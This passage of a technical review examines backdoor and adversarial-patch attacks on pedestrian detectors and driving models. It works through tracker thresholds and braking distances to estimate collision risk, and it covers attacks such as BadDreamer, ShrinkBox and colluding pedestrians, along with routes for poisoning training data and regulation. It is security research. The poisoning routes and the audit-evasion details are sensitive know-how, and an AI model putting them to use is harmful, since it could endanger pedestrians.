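The abstract gives the loss of clean accuracy as less than 4%, but the repaired detectors lost 5 to 8 points of clean mAP compared with the backdoored ones. That figure fits only a comparison with plain fine-tuning, which had already lowered clean mAP by about 6 points.

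The results on patched images also need independent confirmation. After the repair, each detector scored exactly the same on patched and clean images in all six of Zhang's precision measures. Luo and colleagues' clean-trained Faster R-CNN lost 2.2 points from patches of the same proportions, so it would be surprising if four repaired detectors lost nothing. Zhang also does not report the ASR.

### Which defences researchers have tested on people

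Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse and fine-tuning on backdoors that hide people, and Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on the same kind of backdoor. All these tests used digital patches on general photographs from VOC and COCO, not street scenes. Zhang shows one picture in which a repaired detector finds a child with a patch, but the numerical results combine all 80 COCO classes.

The closest evidence for a real trigger on real people comes from Ma and colleagues, whose retrained CenterNet still missed the T-shirt wearer in an average of 78.5% of the frames they counted.

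## What would a missed pedestrian mean for a driving system?

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the detector's failures, so an ASR of 90% doesn't mean that a car will hit nine out of ten people who wear the patch. A collision also requires that the person is in the car's path, that the detector keeps missing them until the car can no longer stop in time, and that no other sensor, backup system or driver prevents the crash. Depending on these conditions, the same ASR can lead to almost no collisions or to a collision nearly every time.

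### From a missed box to a missing track

A detector usually sends its boxes to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and estimates where each object is heading. To avoid reacting to single errors, the tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in enough frames, and drops it only after the object has been missing for enough frames. For video at 30 frames a second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives 6 frames to start a track and 60 to drop it. Real systems can drop tracks much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists 4 detections to start a track and 6 misses in a row to drop it for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and 3 and 5 for Autoware.

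If a pedestrian wears the patch from the moment she comes into view, the first setting matters most. Suppose a tracker needs 3 detections in 5 frames, the detector finds her in a share q of frames, and the misses are independent. The chance of starting a track in a given window of 5 frames is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

With a per-frame ASR of 90%, q is 0.1 and the chance is 0.9%. With an ASR of 50%, it is 50%.

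The tracker gets many such windows, however, because a new one begins with every frame. A car at 50 km/h takes about 2.8 seconds to go from 60 metres to 21 metres away from a person, and 21 metres is roughly its stopping distance. At 30 frames a second, that gives the tracker 84 frames in which to start a track in time:

| Rule for starting a track | ASR 90%: one window | ASR 90%: 84 frames | ASR 50%: one window | ASR 50%: 84 frames |
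|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 detections in 5 frames | 0.9% | 29% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 3 detections in a row | 0.1% | 7% | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| 4 detections in a row | 0.01% | 0.7% | 6.3% | 95% |

These figures depend on misses being independent from frame to frame, which is the only reason an attack with an ASR of 50% looks almost harmless. If the detector missed the same half of the people in every frame, those people would never get a track, whichever rule the tracker used.

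A detector can miss a pedestrian for many frames in a row. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which tests adversarial patches without a backdoor, a car drove at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood facing the camera with an A4 printout on their chest. Once the car was within 4 metres, the detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for more than two seconds without a break. A car at that speed covers 4 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so the miss lasted for nearly all of the remaining approach. The study reports the longest unbroken miss in each video, which is a better guide to danger than the per-frame ASR.

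If the tracker is already following someone when the patch comes into view, perhaps because she turns around, the detector must miss her in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops her. Assuming independent misses, the chance of such a run starting at a given frame is 0.2% with an ASR of 90% and 30% with an ASR of 98%. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on detection alone would need a rate above 98%. That conclusion depends heavily on the 60-frame setting. With Apollo's 6 frames, an ASR of 90% gives a 53% chance. Keeping tracks for longer also doesn't protect a person the tracker never started following.

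### Late detection and braking distance

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a steady deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres before it brakes and 13.8 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. If the detector first finds the person at a shorter distance d, the car is still moving when it reaches her:

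impact speed = √( v² − 2a(d − v × t) )

| First detected at | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 m | stops about 4 m short |
| 18 m | hits the person at 22 km/h |
| 15 m | hits the person at 32 km/h |
| 10 m | hits the person at 44 km/h |
| under 7 m | hits the person at 50 km/h |

If the detector first finds the pedestrian at 15 metres instead of 21, the car therefore hits her at 32 km/h instead of narrowly missing her. Missing her at 50 metres would have no effect if the detector found her at 30. Misses at 5 metres also hardly matter, because at this travelling speed the car can no longer avoid her.

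The tracker also adds delay, because four detections at 10 frames a second take at least 0.3 seconds from first to last. The car travels another 4 metres in that time. Gentler braking has a larger effect. At 3.4 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h rises to 35 metres. Feifel and colleagues must have assumed a slower response or gentler braking, since they estimated 22 metres for 30 km/h, while the formula gives 9 metres with a 0.5-second response and braking at 7 m/s².

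A backdoor can also delay braking when the detector still finds the object. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) attacked a warning system that estimates distance from the size of the box, roughly as d = k/h + c, where h is the box's height and k and c are fitted constants. The attack poisoned 4% of the training objects by shrinking their boxes enough to make a car seem 5 metres farther away. On KITTI street scenes, the average distance error for cars carrying the trigger patch rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. If a vehicle needs all the available distance to stop and starts braking 5 metres too late, at 7 m/s², it reaches the obstacle at 30 km/h. However, Shahzad and colleagues measured distances in still images and didn't simulate braking.

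### From attack success rate to collision rate

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much detection failures affect driving. They filmed stop signs with adversarial patches on a real road, from 45 metres to 4 metres away, and calculated the detection rate in each distance band. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers, and deleted its stop-sign detections at random to match the measured rates.

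None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although one had an attack success rate of 71.2%. The detectors missed the sign mostly at long range, and the tracker had picked it up before the car needed to brake.

That 71.2% miss rate is also only about 5 points higher than the 66.4% for the sign without a patch. Both figures are averages over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, the detector, YOLOv2, never found the sign even without a patch.

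The test was repeated with a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt. For YOLOv3, the shirt's attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8% at 10 to 15 metres, 32.2% at 15 to 20 metres, 75.7% at 20 to 25 metres and about 90% or more beyond that. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph (40 km/h), in five at 30 mph and in eight at 35 mph. The shirt and its ASR were the same each time, but at the higher speeds the car had to start braking from a distance at which the detector usually missed the wearer.

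Across three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the pattern to work best at the distances where a detection can still prevent a collision, and the rate rose to 82%. Both rates come from ten runs per setting. Deleting detections at random again assumes that misses are independent.

A backdoor's effectiveness might vary differently with distance. The adversarial shirt was weakest at close range, whereas Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor was close to 100% effective within a few metres. They didn't test it beyond 10 metres, though. A car travelling at 50 km/h has time to stop if its detector finds the wearer at 30 metres, but it hits her at 44 km/h if the detector keeps missing her until 10 metres.

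### Other sensors, the planner and the driver

Whether lidar or radar makes up for a camera's miss depends on how the system combines the sensors' output. Cao and colleagues describe early fusion, which merges the sensors' raw data; late fusion, which combines separate decisions based on each sensor's results; and deep fusion, which mixes data, features and decisions.

Suppose that, in a late-fusion system, the camera detects a patched person 10% of the time and the radar detects her 95% of the time, independently. If either sensor can trigger braking, the system responds in 95.5% of cases. If the designers require both to detect her, to prevent needless braking, it responds in only 9.5%. In early or deep fusion, one network combines the data from all the sensors, and poisoned training can affect how it does so. Lidar detectors can also be backdoored. *MOBA* (2025) used "Baby on Board" signs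 on a vehicle as physical triggers for them. Cao and colleagues add that some companies rely mainly on cameras, which leaves less data from other sensors to compensate for a miss.

Detecting a person doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will brake. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed her class several times, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. No backdoor was involved, but the crash shows how unstable perception output can leave a planner without a usable prediction.

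*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models that turn images into driving decisions and can describe the scene in words. In one closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what it sees next, the researchers inserted a stationary vehicle into 24 reconstructed road scenes. The frontal collision rate rose from about one in four to about four in five, even though nobody had attacked the model. For a system like this, restoring a pedestrian's detection might not prevent the crash.

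In a partially automated car, a human driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over, so they may brake for a pedestrian the detector missed. A fully driverless car has no human driver to do this.

### The colluding pedestrians

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put adversarial patterns on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The pattern, concealed in a picture of a red camellia, was meant to make the car detect a stop sign and halt, not to hide the pedestrians. They didn't poison the driving agent, SimLingo, which they chose because it was the only one of the 27 available to them that obeyed stop signs properly.

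With one pedestrian, the car never made a false stop in ten runs, whether the person stood still or walked. The pattern still affected perception. With a standing pedestrian, the agent reported a stop sign 18.2 times per run on average, compared with 10.1 times when the shirt was plain.

The researchers then split the pattern between two people so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The attack also failed in all ten runs when the pair stood still, but the car stopped in five of ten when they walked along the pavement at about its speed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think that walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so that repeated stop-sign detections slowed the car before it reached the junction.

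The evidence that motion matters is fairly good. If it made no difference, a split as uneven as five stops against none would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence that the adversarial pattern matters is much weaker. Two walking pedestrians with the ordinary camellia on their shirts stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two in plain shirts stopped it in one. The difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the camellia could easily be chance. The paper's claim that the walking attack "reliably" stops the car is too strong, because the attack worked in only five of ten runs.

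For disappearance attacks, the experiment suggests only that brief perception errors may not change how a car drives, while persistent ones may. A pedestrian must go undetected long enough to keep the car from braking, whereas a phantom stop sign must persist long enough to make it brake. The experiment does not estimate how often a backdoored detector would cause a collision.

### Backdoors in complete driving systems

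There seems to be no published closed-loop test of a backdoored pedestrian detector. The closest experiments either attack other parts of a driving system or stop before the car reacts.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, came closest to testing a missed pedestrian. They poisoned a world model, a network that predicts the next few video frames and passes its internal representation of them to a module that plans the car's path. In 5% of the training clips, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet appeared in the first four frames and was absent from the next four. They trained the planning module only on correct driving data.

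When the rider appeared in all four input frames, the poisoned model left him out of its predicted future in 92.5% of cases. In 86.2% of cases, it both left him out and planned to drive on, so when he was missing from the prediction, the planner continued about 93% of the time. The system trained on clean data made both errors in 12.5% of cases. The poisoned model also made both errors for 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles, which suggests that the backdoor affected road users other than its target.

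These are planned paths, and Shuai and colleagues state that they didn't measure closed-loop collisions. They count a plan as unsafe if it continues forward by at least 1.0, presumably in metres, when the car should yield. Under some of those plans, the car might still have stopped before reaching the rider. The system also used only a front camera.

Backdoors have caused real vehicles to hit objects, but not people. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, as the trigger for a network that finds lane markings. A small unmanned ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left one and drove into roadside trees. The paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no crash rate. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested a pre-release commercial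 vehicle, which hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten trials with an A4-sized trigger in view and in none without it. The paper attributes the two trials in which the attack failed to distance and viewing angle.

Other researchers have attacked the driving policy itself, in ways that don't depend on a pedestrian going undetected. In *Don't Watch Me* (2022), a simulated car crashed soon after nearby vehicles moved in a trigger pattern. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the paths of several vehicles as the trigger against five driving agents.

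Simulators can already run the whole chain from detection to braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) connected lidar detection, tracking, motion prediction and cruise control in CARLA, and had a second car send falsified data that made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane. The car braked late in four of ten cases. In the worst case, it was still doing 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which involves no attack, ran 155 simulated routes, each under three traffic patterns, and counted missed braking, needless hard braking and preventable collisions. Those counts would be far more informative about a backdoored pedestrian detector than its attack success rate.

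### Who could poison the training data?

Han and colleagues consider outside annotation companies the likely route for an attack, and *Camouflage Backdoor Attack against Pedestrian Detection* makes the same argument. Both describe outsourced annotation as common in autonomous driving. Han and colleagues cite a market analysis of the annotation industry, which is evidence that carmakers buy these services, but not that they are easy to infiltrate. The danger depends on how many annotators see each image and how the customer checks their work.

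An annotator can delete boxes but normally works on images that somebody else took, so the trigger would already have to be in them. An attacker could put it there by changing the scene in front of the camera. *Bait and Switch* (2020) tested this in the CARLA simulator on a network trained with images of traffic lights. The attack changed the surroundings, but not the lights or their labels, while a car recorded data in a new town, so the car's own recordings poisoned the next round of training. Most disappearance attacks on pedestrian detectors assume more access, because the attacker edits both the images and the labels.

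Anyone who publishes a dataset has that access. Developers have reasons to distrust unknown data, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned training data that also raises a model's score on a popular benchmark. The paper reports success in three tasks and five attack scenarios. A team competing for benchmark scores would have a reason to use the data, and the poisoned model would score higher on the team's usual test.

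Attackers have the most control when they supply the pretrained weights. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, where altering the data alone often failed. Shuai and colleagues say that developers often adapt driving models from public checkpoints, but they give no figures for vehicles on sale.

Checking the labels for missing boxes helps against only some attacks. The attack by Shahzad and colleagues leaves a box on every object. In their example, the poisoned box has 34% less area than the original, so the two have an IoU of 0.66. An audit that accepts any IoU above 0.5 would pass it.

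All of these attacks are experiments by researchers. They show that poisoning can work, but they are not evidence that anyone has put a backdoor into a vehicle on public roads.

### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, which include the EU members, the UK and Japan. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and manage risks from suppliers, which can include annotation companies and sellers of pretrained detectors. But the regulation is general and prescribes no test for poisoned training data, so whether a manufacturer checks for it depends largely on its own risk assessment.

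ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the life cycle of a dataset from requirements to maintenance. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The specification mainly addresses errors and inadequate performance rather than deliberate sabotage, but a developer who follows it should be better able to find a poisoned batch by using records of where the images and labels came from.

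Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions data poisoning by name and requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against the manipulation of training data and pretrained components. Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to cars, however, because Article 2 leaves vehicles to the EU's existing type-approval laws. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new technical rules under those laws. Until it does, Article 15 places no direct obligation on the carmaker, but a buyer of a pedestrian detector can use it to decide what to ask a supplier for.
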